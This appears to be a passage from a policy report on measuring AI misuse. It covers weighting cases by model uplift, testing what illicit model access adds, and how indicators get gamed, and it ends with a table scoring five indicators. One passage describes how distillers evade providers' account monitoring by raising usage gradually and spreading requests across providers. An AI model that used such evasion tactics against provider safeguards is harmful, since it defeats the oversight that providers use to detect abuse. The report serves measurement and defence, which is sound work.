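Weighting each case by the difference between the success rates with and without the model works better here than using their ratio, which is infinite for a user who would have had no chance without the model. Suppose that a model raises the success rate of phishing from 20% to 22% and of network break-ins from 30% to 60%. One quarter has 90 phishing cases and 10 break-ins, and the next has 150 and 4. The number of cases rises by 54%, from 100 to 154, but the expected number of extra successes falls from 4.8 to 4.2. Whoever compiles the indicator could also multiply each weight by the damage a success would do.

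A test of what an illicit channel adds should give the comparison group the best open-weight model as well as web search. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time with search, 35% with an open-weight model and 45% with a closed one. The closed model's uplift over search is 35 percentage points, but stolen access to it adds only 10 points over the open-weight model. That figure will shrink each time somebody releases a better open model, so the indicator's weights need regular updates.

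The weights would be rough for years, and a mistake in one could distort the total. But using an unweighted count means assuming that the model helped equally in every case, which is almost certainly wrong. Whoever compiles the figures can publish both the count and the weighted total so that readers can see how much the weights matter.

### When the indicator becomes a target

People change their behaviour once a figure affects their reputation, budget or sales. A likely example is that open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks their developers may work harder to raise scores on the public tests, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are.

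A provider can ban thousands of trivial accounts to appear vigilant, or stop looking for accounts to ban to appear safe. If a minister judges an agency by the origin share, the agency can set aside difficult cases as untraceable. Governments that want tighter export controls have reason to prefer high estimates of smuggling, while chip companies have reason to prefer low ones.

People also adapt to avoid the indicators meant to detect them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. Distillers can read that advice and increase their usage gradually. They already spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them, so each provider may count fewer requests while the total stays the same.

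The advisory also suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If that works, exchange counts could stay high while distillers gain less and less from the exchanges. Anyone interpreting the counts would need to know when the practice began.

A measure is harder to game when its details are unpredictable. An outside body could make test purchases on random dates, keep its decoy keys secret and audit randomly chosen accounts. It could still publish the results and, after a delay, the methods.

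### How the indicators score

The table scores each indicator by how well it has performed where there is evidence, and otherwise by how much the test could reveal. Prices and exchange counts are the most promising, as long as someone collects them daily or weekly. Ban counts are the least useful, because so much besides misuse affects them. None of the five is a good guide to harm.

| Indicator | Planted cases | Later facts | Dated shocks | Separate measures | Later harm |
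|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin share | Good, and reveals wrong answers | Fair, when courts establish an origin | Poor, because a shock implies no particular change | Fair, if a second team traces the same cases | Poor, because it measures tracing |
| Ban counts | Good | Poor | Poor, because users can react in opposite ways | Poor, because staffing and rules differ between companies | Poor |
| Chip estimates | Difficult | Mixed, because reporting on B200s held up but the Megaspeed allowance may be too low | Poor so far, because the model assumes an effect of the H20 ban | Fair, though the estimates share sources | Poor, because most uses of chips are harmless |
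| Prices | Good, through test purchases | Poor | Good, if weekly and for one product | Fair, if several firms follow different sellers | Poor, because many buyers only want a discount |
| Exchange counts | Good, with a mock campaign | Mixed, because the first count may have missed Alibaba | Good, with daily counts for each model | Fair, alongside comparisons of the models' answers | Poor, because copying may add little capability |
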